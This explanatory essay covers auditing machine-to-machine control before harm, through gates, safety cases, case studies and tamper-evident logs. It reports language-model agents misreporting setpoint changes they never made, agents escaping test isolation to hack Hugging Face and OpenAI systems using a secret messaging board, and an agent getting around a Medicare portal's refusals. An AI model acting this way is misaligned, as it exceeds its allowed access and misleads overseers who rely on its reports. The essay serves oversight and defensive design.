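# Auditing automated decisions when one machine controls another, before harm occurs

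## What does it mean to audit one machine's control of another before harm occurs?

Auditing an automated decision means checking whether it is correct, authorised and safe. Auditors of accounts or loan decisions mostly work from records after the event, and the organisation can usually correct any errors they find. When the decision is an order to a physical machine, an error may overheat a vessel or move a vehicle before an auditor finds it. Engineers therefore try to finish as much of the audit as they can before the order takes effect.

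The control chain is the sequence from sensor to commanding machine to controlled machine through which an automated command takes physical effect. The commanding machine decides on the command and issues it. It may be a fixed program, a controller trained on data, or a language-model agent, which is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A gate is a component between the two machines that admits, changes or refuses each command.

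### From a request to a valve

Suppose a language-model agent helps run a chemical plant and asks the plant's programmable controller to change a setpoint, the value that the operators want the plant to hold. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes industrial control as a set of loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint and works out a correction. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) carries out the correction, the process shifts, and the sensor measures again. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that does this job continuously.

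Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint for an inner one. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The agent in the example acts as an outer loop. It changes the setpoint, and the PLC moves the valves. The agent therefore doesn't have to do the fast work, but the inner loop will drive the plant toward the setpoint just as efficiently when the setpoint is bad.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested an arrangement of this kind on a real plant in Daejeon, South Korea, that dries air for the kind of manufacturing room that needs very low humidity. In one task, they asked an agent to raise the dew point (a measure of how much moisture air holds) of the air leaving a test chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when it saw the dew point nearing the upper part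 of the band. The programmable logic controller (PLC) handled the rest of the control.

A plant that handles dangerous materials surrounds these loops with further layers of protection. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) lists them in the order used by the process industry's safety standard. The first layer is the design of the process itself, followed by the basic control system and then alarms watched by an operator. The next layers are mechanical protection and safety instrumented systems, which shut the process down or limit the damage. The last is the emergency plans of the plant and the surrounding community. A properly independent safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so it shuts the plant down if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever setpoint the agent has requested.

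The shutdown system responds to the state of the process, while a gate responds to the command. Plants had both long before language models. HSE, the British safety regulator, says the normal functions of plant control include automatically ending a hazard once it has begun and, separately, preventing control actions, automatic or manual, that might start one. Interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, have done the second job for decades. A plant that relied on the shutdown system alone would leave every serious mistake by the agent to one of its last defences, and would have to stop the process each time that defence worked.

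CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, sorts plant computing into levels, from field devices (level 0) and local controllers (level 1) up to business networks (levels 4 and 5). It places predictive models in the operational levels and language models typically in the business levels, perhaps working on exported data. An agent that writes setpoints is unusual because it crosses that boundary. The guidance adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In the example, the agent makes an operating decision and the shutdown system makes the safety decision, but the two are not fully separate, since a poor setpoint can hold a plant close to its trip limit for hours.

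### Before service, before the command, and afterwards

People can check the agent before they put it into service, before each command takes effect, and later, from records. The first two checks are before-the-fact audits, and the last is an after-the-fact audit.

A check made before a system enters service usually produces a safety case. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. They divide the system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, so that analysts can look separately for errors in the machine's picture of the world and for bad decisions made on a correct picture. Work at this stage has no real-time deadline. It can keep an unfit machine out of the plant and remove a fault that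 would otherwise recur in every command, but it cannot cover a situation that nobody thought to describe. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within the environment its developers defined, and their method includes a separate phase for operation outside it.

The Daejeon study illustrates how narrow a good test result can be. Before the live runs, Joo and Kim tested four models on nine reading and diagnosis tasks replayed from the plant's records. The largest model, GLM-5.2, given a written description of the plant, avoided the most plausible misjudgement in 97.8% of its trials. In each live run of the same model, between 24% and 68% of its factual claims had no support in the evidence available to it at that point. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. But the replayed tasks gave the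 agent read-only tools, so they could hardly have shown how it would report changes it was supposed to make itself.

The gate is the software that checks each command before it is carried out. In Daejeon, every command in every run went through the same gate. It checked, in order, whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was within limits on its size, the hourly and cumulative totals, and the waiting time since the last change. If the command passed, the gate wrote the value, read it back and logged it. It also logged refusals. The cumulative limit is needed because a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, can add up to a large one.

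Of the 61 commands that reached this gate in 14 runs, it refused 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the permitted step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not the limits, which the agents had to discover by being refused, so the 41% refusal rate should not be read as a rate of dangerous errors. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The refusals show that the gate enforced its limits and that an agent will try whatever its knowledge of the plant connects with its goal, but they are little evidence of how much harm the gate prevented.

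A gate only checks the commands it receives, so it can do nothing when a command never comes. In one temperature run, the agent issued none for three hours. The gate will also admit a mistaken command that is within the limits, and if it relies on a faulty sensor, it will apply the right rule to an inaccurate reading.

An audit from records comes too late to prevent the harm it investigates, but it can prevent the next one by showing which component failed. It can also settle what happened when accounts differ. CISA accordingly advises operators to log the decisions of AI systems under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. If the process is slow, records can also help someone reverse a bad command in time, though a pressure surge happens too fast for this. The test chamber in Daejeon responded to a new supply-air temperature with a time constant of about three hours,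 so someone who read the log ten minutes after a bad command could still have reversed it before most of the effect arrived.

### Wiener on criticism that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described this dependence on time more generally. He conceded that people may in principle be able to understand every element of a machine they have built, but not necessarily in less time than the machine takes to act. Machines already worked faster than people on a limited range of tasks, and people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. The machine would remain open to human criticism in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener argued that people's understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to prevent disaster.

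His evidence was slight by later standards. He pointed to draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat their programmer using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. But his argument does not depend on this example, and it holds even if the machine is only faster than its maker, not cleverer.

Wiener added that people need information to control a machine, because they act by observing the results of their actions and adjusting. Being able to change the machine's course is therefore not enough, since a person may lack the information needed to know when to do so. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator may have a working stop button but not know when to press it.

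In Daejeon, the dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its band, which is slow enough for any supervisor, but in at least four of the 14 runs the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the discrepancy to the plant. A supervisor who had full power to intervene but saw only the agent's messages would have believed that all five changes had been made. Joo and Kim conclude that the record should be the gate's log, not the agent's account.

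Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This remedy relies almost entirely on checking the machine before it enters service. He did not discuss using a second machine, as fast as the first, to interfere.

### Bainbridge on the monitor's task

Wiener's operator is too slow. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the operator may also be the wrong person to judge. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants in which computers ran the normal operation and people watched for trouble.

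1. Designers install the automatic controller because it can do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working.
2. If the designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them more quickly than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply more exact criteria.
3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
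4. What remains is to watch from a higher level and judge whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable".
5. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate in this setting, the same judgement cannot settle which decisions to accept.

She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Even a perfectly attentive operator would face this problem. The difficulty of staying alert is a separate problem, for which she cited experiments showing that people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour.

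The argument rests on speed and competence, and in a given plant one may apply without the other. The Daejeon agents issued between four and five commands per run on average, some of them hours apart, and a person could have read every one. Owners may also automate to save labour or cover the night shift, rather than because people judge badly. Operators at Daejeon routinely change setpoints themselves, and their opinion on whether 6% humidity is sensible is worth having. The conclusion applies most strongly where a controller balances many variables at once, faster than anyone can follow, and was bought for that reason.

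Language-model agents complicate the condition that decisions be fully specified, because nobody can write down the complete rule by which such an agent chooses a setpoint. However fast the operator works, there are no rules to check the choice against. The operator has to start by judging whether the choice is acceptable, with less information than Bainbridge's operator had.

Even if correct, the argument rules out only having a person check each decision as the machine makes it. It does not rule out automatic checks, which Bainbridge herself called for. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she held that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. A partial answer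 is that an automatic check can be far simpler than the machine it checks. Runtime assurance, in which a supervisor hands control to a simpler trusted controller, rests on the same idea. An engineer can spend a week examining a list of limits before the agent issues its first command, when speed does not matter. The engineer may still get the limits wrong, but knowing what a chiller will tolerate is usually easier than knowing how best to run it.

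Limits of this kind can prevent a request from being fully met. In the temperature task, Joo and Kim asked for a rise of 0.6 °C. The permitted range of the setpoint would have allowed about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit on changes allowed only about 0.5 °C. That was still enough to enter the target band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C above the starting temperature.

People can also make a coarser check by looking at effects. For computers that catch human errors, Bainbridge recommended placing most checks on the effects of actions, because such checks assume nothing about the strategy behind those actions. The same reasoning applies to a commanding machine whose strategy nobody can follow. An operator who could not have chosen the setpoint can still see that the chamber is too warm. Where AI changes control logic, CISA similarly suggests using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to create points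 at which a person steps in. But checks on effects can reveal a problem too late. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control, and CISA cautions that problems under active AI control can escalate before operators notice them. A check on effects therefore has to include how much the controller is compensating to keep the readings normal.

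The remaining option is to change the machine. Bainbridge wrote that if the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can understand, and work at a rate the operator can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient method. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace its reasoning back to where the disagreement starts. This makes the plant somewhat less efficient and gives the operator more work. Bainbridge cites one study in which performance was worse with the computer's help than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

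## What has gone wrong when control chains were not checked in time?

The decisions in the following cases were easier to judge than those facing Bainbridge's monitor, who has to assess decisions that a machine makes better than a person would. A competent person would have refused a command that sent an airliner diving out of level flight, or one that turned a broker's 212 customer orders into millions of trades, if they had seen it coming. The hard part was seeing such a command, understanding it and being able to stop it in the time available, which ranged from less than two seconds on an aircraft to almost three months on a government website.

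Investigators wrote about these cases because a control chain had failed, so the cases can show where a check was missing, but not how often similar checks work.

### Qantas Flight 72 (2008)

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its explanation in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

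The control chain began with three air data inertial reference units. These supply data on the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight control computers read these data and move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

The computers compared angle-of-attack values from three units and, when all three agreed, used the average of the first and second. If the first or second differed significantly from the others, the computers instead used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This was generally very effective, but if one unit produced repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, a later spike could enter the calculation as if it were a genuine reading.

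At 04:40:26 Universal Time, the first unit began to send intermittent false values for every parameter. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Caution messages and contradictory stall and overspeed warnings followed within five seconds. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other instruments, which were steady, and sent for the first officer, who was on a break. At 04:42:27, two minutes and one second after the false data began, the computers commanded the nose down.

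The order lasted less than two seconds. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the flight control system did not respond for about two seconds, during which the aircraft dropped about 150 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down came two minutes and 41 seconds after the first, while the crew were still working through the messages on their screen.

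Once the computers had issued the command, even a pilot who reacted at once was too late. The crew had a better chance to intervene in the two minutes before it. Switching off the faulty unit then would probably have ended the false data, since the fault persisted only until someone shut the unit down. But the crew had no reason to think the unit threatened the flight controls. It had marked its false air data as valid, and no message before the first pitch-down indicated a flight control problem or required urgent action. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

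Flight recorder data showed that the elevators had moved on the computers' command, which ruled out turbulence. Investigators also worked out that the unit had probably been labelling the values of other parameters as angle of attack. They never found out what triggered this. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration and electromagnetic interference each unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle was responsible. Good records allowed them to reconstruct the command and the data behind it, and engineers could correct the design without knowing the original cause.

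The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, but without disturbing the flight path. When Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, its engineers used peer review, a safety assessment, testing and simulation, but none of these exposed the problem. The ATSB concluded that the process had not fully considered frequent spikes in the data. It also noted that this was the only such upset in more than 28 million flight hours, which put the design within the certification limit for an event of this severity. The A330 had passed a demanding advance audit, and arguably deserved to, but the audit left out a combination of faults that the engineers had not imagined.

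Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the failure and then redesigned how the computers process angle of attack. The units' manufacturer promised to improve their built-in tests, none of which could detect this type of false air data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019)

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. If a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, the aircraft's automatic MCAS function moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to pitch the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty.

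The A330 failure required an unusual pattern of errors to get past a comparison of three values, but on the 737 MAX one bad sensor was enough to make MCAS act on a false value. The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time, so it had no second value for comparison. An engineer could have found the danger by asking what would happen if the sensor was wrong.

According to KNKT, the same aircraft had similar problems on the flight before the accident, after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. The entry in the defect record after that flight was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault. A full entry would have served as an audit of that flight and as a check before the next one. The missing record therefore mattered before the accident, while the records in the Qantas case were mainly useful afterwards.

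The pilots had thirteen minutes, compared with the two seconds on Flight 72. But AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes the finding that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the automated system. Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Like Wiener's operator with a working stop button, they had the formal authority to override the machine, but they lacked the information to use it well.

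The 737 MAX stayed in service after the first crash, even though that crash was a warning. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. Regulators around the world then grounded the type. Between the two crashes, the manufacturer and the regulators had more than four months to change MCAS or stop the flights, compared with the few minutes available to the pilots in the cockpit.

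The single sensor was one of several causes of the crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the disaster. Design, training and maintenance all played a role. Design is the easiest of these to fix, because a comparison of two sensors, once built in, protects every flight, while training and maintenance have to succeed again with every crew and every repair.

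Boeing's response to the Indonesian report described three changes to the MCAS software. MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false angle of attack, and would never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so MCAS stays off when they disagree. That is a reasonable choice for a function that pilots can fly without. The limit of one activation serves the same purpose as the cumulative limit on the Daejeon plant.

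Boeing said that these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring. The ATSB was similarly confident about the redesigned A330. Both claims are plausible, but each covers only the failure that had already happened.

### Knight Capital (2012)

At Knight Capital, an American broker, the harm was financial. Customers' orders went to an automated router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the stock exchanges until it had filled the parent.

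On 1 August 2012, the router was processing 212 small orders from retail customers. Over 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders to the market and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order, or about 1,500 a second.

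The immediate cause was an incomplete software update. Feldman's summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers, and no second technician checked the work. The old code on that server had once kept a running total so that the server would stop sending child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight had moved this feature elsewhere in the software and never retested the old code.

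The running total worked as a gate because it could show when a customer's order had been filled. A computer could apply it using only the number of shares ordered and the number already bought, without assessing whether the trade was wise. The check could have run as fast as the router, so the speed of trading did not rule it out. Knight had already devised the right check, then disconnected it without noticing. A plant that moves an interlock during maintenance risks the same mistake, and an engineer who reads only the original design would miss it, because the design still shows the interlock in place.

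People also had a chance to intervene. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports, from the regulator's findings, that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began. The 45 minutes that followed were long enough to shut down a router, even if nobody could have examined the trades one by one. Knight seems to have lacked a rule requiring a stop after such messages, or a person on duty whose job was to act on them.

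Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute that the router ran. It merged with another trading firm the following year and paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges. In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) said that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit the risks of its market access and did not adequately review whether its controls worked. This was the first enforcement action under the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have such controls. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale drew brokers' attention to, among other things, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

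The penalty was less than 3% of the loss. Knight therefore had a far stronger financial reason to test the check than any fine would have given it, but still didn't test it. This is some evidence against relying on owners' self-interest to keep such checks working, although it comes from only one firm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (2026)

In the two incidents of 2026, language-model agents controlled other organisations' servers. No physical equipment moved, but the incidents are relevant because the agents acted on real systems without authorisation, and the dates are known well enough to measure how long each stage of the response took.

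In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Several boundaries failed, any one of which should have contained the models.

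According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the target, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, and published its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The attack was traced to OpenAI partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from an OpenAI presentation that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Neither company could identify both the agents and their effects from its half of the record.

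The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them. Both articles rely on OpenAI's own account, so they do not confirm each other, but a company has little reason to invent warnings that it overlooked.

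OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to reconstruct what the agents had done. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The analysis is good evidence about the attack, but it doesn't address the more important question of why nobody acted in May and June. On that, the public has mainly OpenAI's word.

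Fortune reports that the analysis of that week focuses on how the agents used a secret messaging board to carry out the attack together. The agents seem to have been trying to solve a test, which would explain the attack without assuming that they meant to cause damage. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers, and OpenAI said that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, also thought that the agent was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and not trying to break things.

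### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal (2026)

The second incident happened first but came to light later. An OpenAI agent had the task of researching public spending on medicine. When it could not obtain some of the data it wanted, it entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out in order, give the following dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

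- **19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.:** the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** the agency's staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox.
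- **15 September, 6 p.m.:** the agency takes the portal offline, having confirmed the weakness that day.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

Other reports put the intrusion on 18 June and its detection on 11 August. The time difference between Australia and California would explain both differences in date.

The first delay was the longest, as nobody noticed for 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The portal was closed less than six days after the email arrived, but more than a day passed before anyone read the email. OpenAI therefore knew for 34 days about a weakness in a government website that others could still have found and used. OpenAI was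 sensible to check the facts, but it could have sent a provisional warning to a named official while it did so.

A direct warning could only have shortened the exposure after the intrusion, which was over within hours at most. To prevent the access, somebody would have needed to watch the agent as it worked or put a barrier in its way that it could not avoid. The portal did have a barrier, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around the system's refusals, in remarks carried by Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agents in Daejeon also kept trying after a refusal, but they had no way around it because every command had to pass through the same gate.

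The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. According to Information Age, Services Australia's security team also checked the agency's own logs to test whether the agent had done only what OpenAI had admitted in its email. This is the right way to use records held by the other side of the chain, because the check does not depend on the honesty or thoroughness of the agent's operator. The logs had been available since June, but the agency had seen no reason to check them earlier.

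OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that this had enabled the company to inform the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, as reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare intrusion and the email, though the evidence is one case and the company's own testimony. The improvement is in notification, since an alarm that sounds after the agent has reached a system is too late to stop the command from taking effect.

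The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all its recommendations on 10 November. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the plans include mandatory reporting of such incidents, which AI companies had previously disclosed at their own discretion, and a regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether the remedies match the findings.

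### What was missing

Flight 72 was the only case in which people had too little time to do much between a recognisable warning and the harm. In the other cases, someone had at least several minutes, and often weeks, but lacked a working check, the necessary knowledge or a duty to respond.

| Case | Record | Check | Time to act | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Good flight data, but the faulty unit marked false values as valid | **Missing** for repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart | **Missing:** two minutes of unclear warnings, then under two seconds | The captain had it, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds |
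| 737 MAX | **Missing in part:** incomplete defect entry after the previous flight | **Missing:** MCAS read one sensor | 13 minutes on Lion Air 610; over four months before the second crash | Pilots had it without the knowledge to use it; regulators grounded the type only after the second crash |
| Knight Capital | Dozens of error messages | **Missing:** the running total no longer stopped orders | Some warning before trading, then 45 minutes | **Missing in practice:** nobody turned the messages into an order to stop |
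| Hugging Face | Logs at both companies, which nobody had joined up | Isolation controls failed | Weeks of warning signs | **Missing in practice:** OpenAI could have stopped the tests but did not act on the signs |
| Medicare portal | Logs existed, but nobody examined them for 54 days | **Missing:** no live monitoring to stop the agent when it went around a refusal | Hours at most before the access; 88 days from access to closure | The agency could close the portal but did not know it needed to |

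## What must be recorded, and what makes the record trustworthy?

Investigators could explain Flight 72 because the aircraft carried a flight data recorder. Larger aircraft began to carry these devices in 1958 (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). Early recorders mainly stored the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including autopilot settings and the state of components.

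Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry a black box that continuously records sensor readings and the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out why a robot had caused an accident. The researchers later built and tested several versions, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

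The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues covers robots that interact with people. For each motor, the recorder can store both the position the controller demanded and the position the motor reached, so a reader of the record can tell a bad command from a good one carried out badly. It can also store each decision with a reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot.

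The draft is a weak basis for audit. Nearly all the operational fields are optional, including the motor positions and the decisions, so a manufacturer could comply while recording little of use. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record has a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the record can compute a new one. A checksum is reasonable protection if the main danger to the data is a crash, but not if the operator may want to rewrite the record.

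Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), extended the proposal to automated systems in transport, healthcare and finance. They wanted recorders to capture near misses as well as accidents, and companies to publish the anonymized data. Every refusal at a gate is a possible near miss, and refusals may be the most useful entries in the log because they can be recorded without anyone being hurt. Falco and colleagues also pointed out that an investigation needs witnesses and physical evidence as well as the recorder's data.

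In Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), Falco argued that even robot lawnmowers should have black box recorders, which are usually assumed to belong only in expensive machines. The article says that Falco's group looks to insurers, courts and customers, not government mandates, to get recorders adopted. The group's paper is less consistent, since it calls for mandatory disclosure of the data. The Knight Capital case is a reason to doubt that commercial interest would be enough.

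### What the record of a command should hold

For commands between machines, organising the record around each command is more useful than sampling many measurements at regular intervals, as a flight recorder does. An investigator usually wants to know who ordered a particular change, with what authority and on what information. Eight recorded items cover most of this.

| Item | What to store | What it helps to settle |
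|---|---|---|
| Inputs as seen | The readings and documents that reached the commanding machine | Whether it decided badly or had bad information |
| Software version | The controller or model, its tools and the gate's rules | Which other machines may have the same fault |
| Identity | Every person and machine in the chain of delegation | Where the order began and who passed it on |
| Authority | The permission or approval, with its limits | Whether the machine was entitled to give the order |
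| Command | The exact value and destination | What the machine asked for |
| Gate verdict | Admitted, changed or refused, and under which rule | Whether the check worked |
| Observed effect | A later measurement from the controlled machine | Whether the change took place |
| Time | A reading from a synchronised clock | Which event came first |

The phrase "as seen" matters because data can change on its way to the decision. On Flight 72, the flight computers sometimes replaced a sensor's reading with a stored value for 1.2 seconds, so a log of only the raw readings would not show what the computers used. *EnvOS* (2026), a method for auditing agents that operate computers, deals with a similar problem by recording separately that a web page was served and that its contents reached the model. Even the second record doesn't show that the model used the contents.

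Identity becomes difficult to trace when one agent assigns work to another. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), treats traceable identity as a separate principle, meaning that people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with whose authorisation. Each agent needs its own credentials, with a limited scope and lifetime, and proof of who delegated the task to it. An agent should not log in as the user. If the agents in Daejeon had used an operator's password, their changes would have been logged as the operator's, and the gate could not have checked whether a person had recently written to the plant.

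Some agents exist for only a few minutes while they complete one part of a task, so giving them permanent identities is impractical. Bengio and colleagues point to temporary credentials as the alternative. The log must then record who created each temporary agent. Otherwise, an investigator could trace a credential only to an agent that no longer exists.

Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order, even inside one machine. The Flight 72 autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began. If the two events had been recorded in separate logs, a three-second error in one clock could have made the disconnection appear to come first. Numbering the entries gives a reliable order without a clock, but only within a single log.

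Researchers agree less about whether to record a language model's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log it, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave it out of *Agent Flight Recorder*, their logging system for agents, because the reasoning varies in form between models and raises privacy concerns, and because model providers may forbid customers to store it. An auditor can check the inputs, command and effect without it. Whether the reasoning explains the decision at all is a separate question.

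### How a log reveals tampering

An operator who has caused an accident may be tempted to edit the log. The standard defence uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte codes. The same data always gives the same code, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code.

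In a hash chain, each code depends on the new entry and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the code for entry i. As a stand-in for H that is simple enough to work out by hand, we can multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits, starting from a code of 0. Suppose the log holds four humidity setpoints in tenths of a percent, and someone later changes the second from 60 to 56.

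| Entry | Original value | Original code | Altered value | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 56 | 06 |
| 3 | 55 | 25 | 55 | 97 |
| 4 | 52 | 27 | 52 | 31 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 06 at the second entry, where the log still has 10. The forger can hide this mismatch by replacing that code and all the later ones, but the log then ends in 31. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final code, 27, can see that the log has changed.

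The forger can easily cheat the toy arithmetic by also changing the third entry to 83, which returns that entry's code to 25, so the log again ends in 27. A real hash function prevents this because nobody can find the equivalent of 83 in a reasonable time.

The log still needs an outside copy of the final code, because a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards, or delete the fourth entry and leave a valid chain that ends in 25. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, the log may provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

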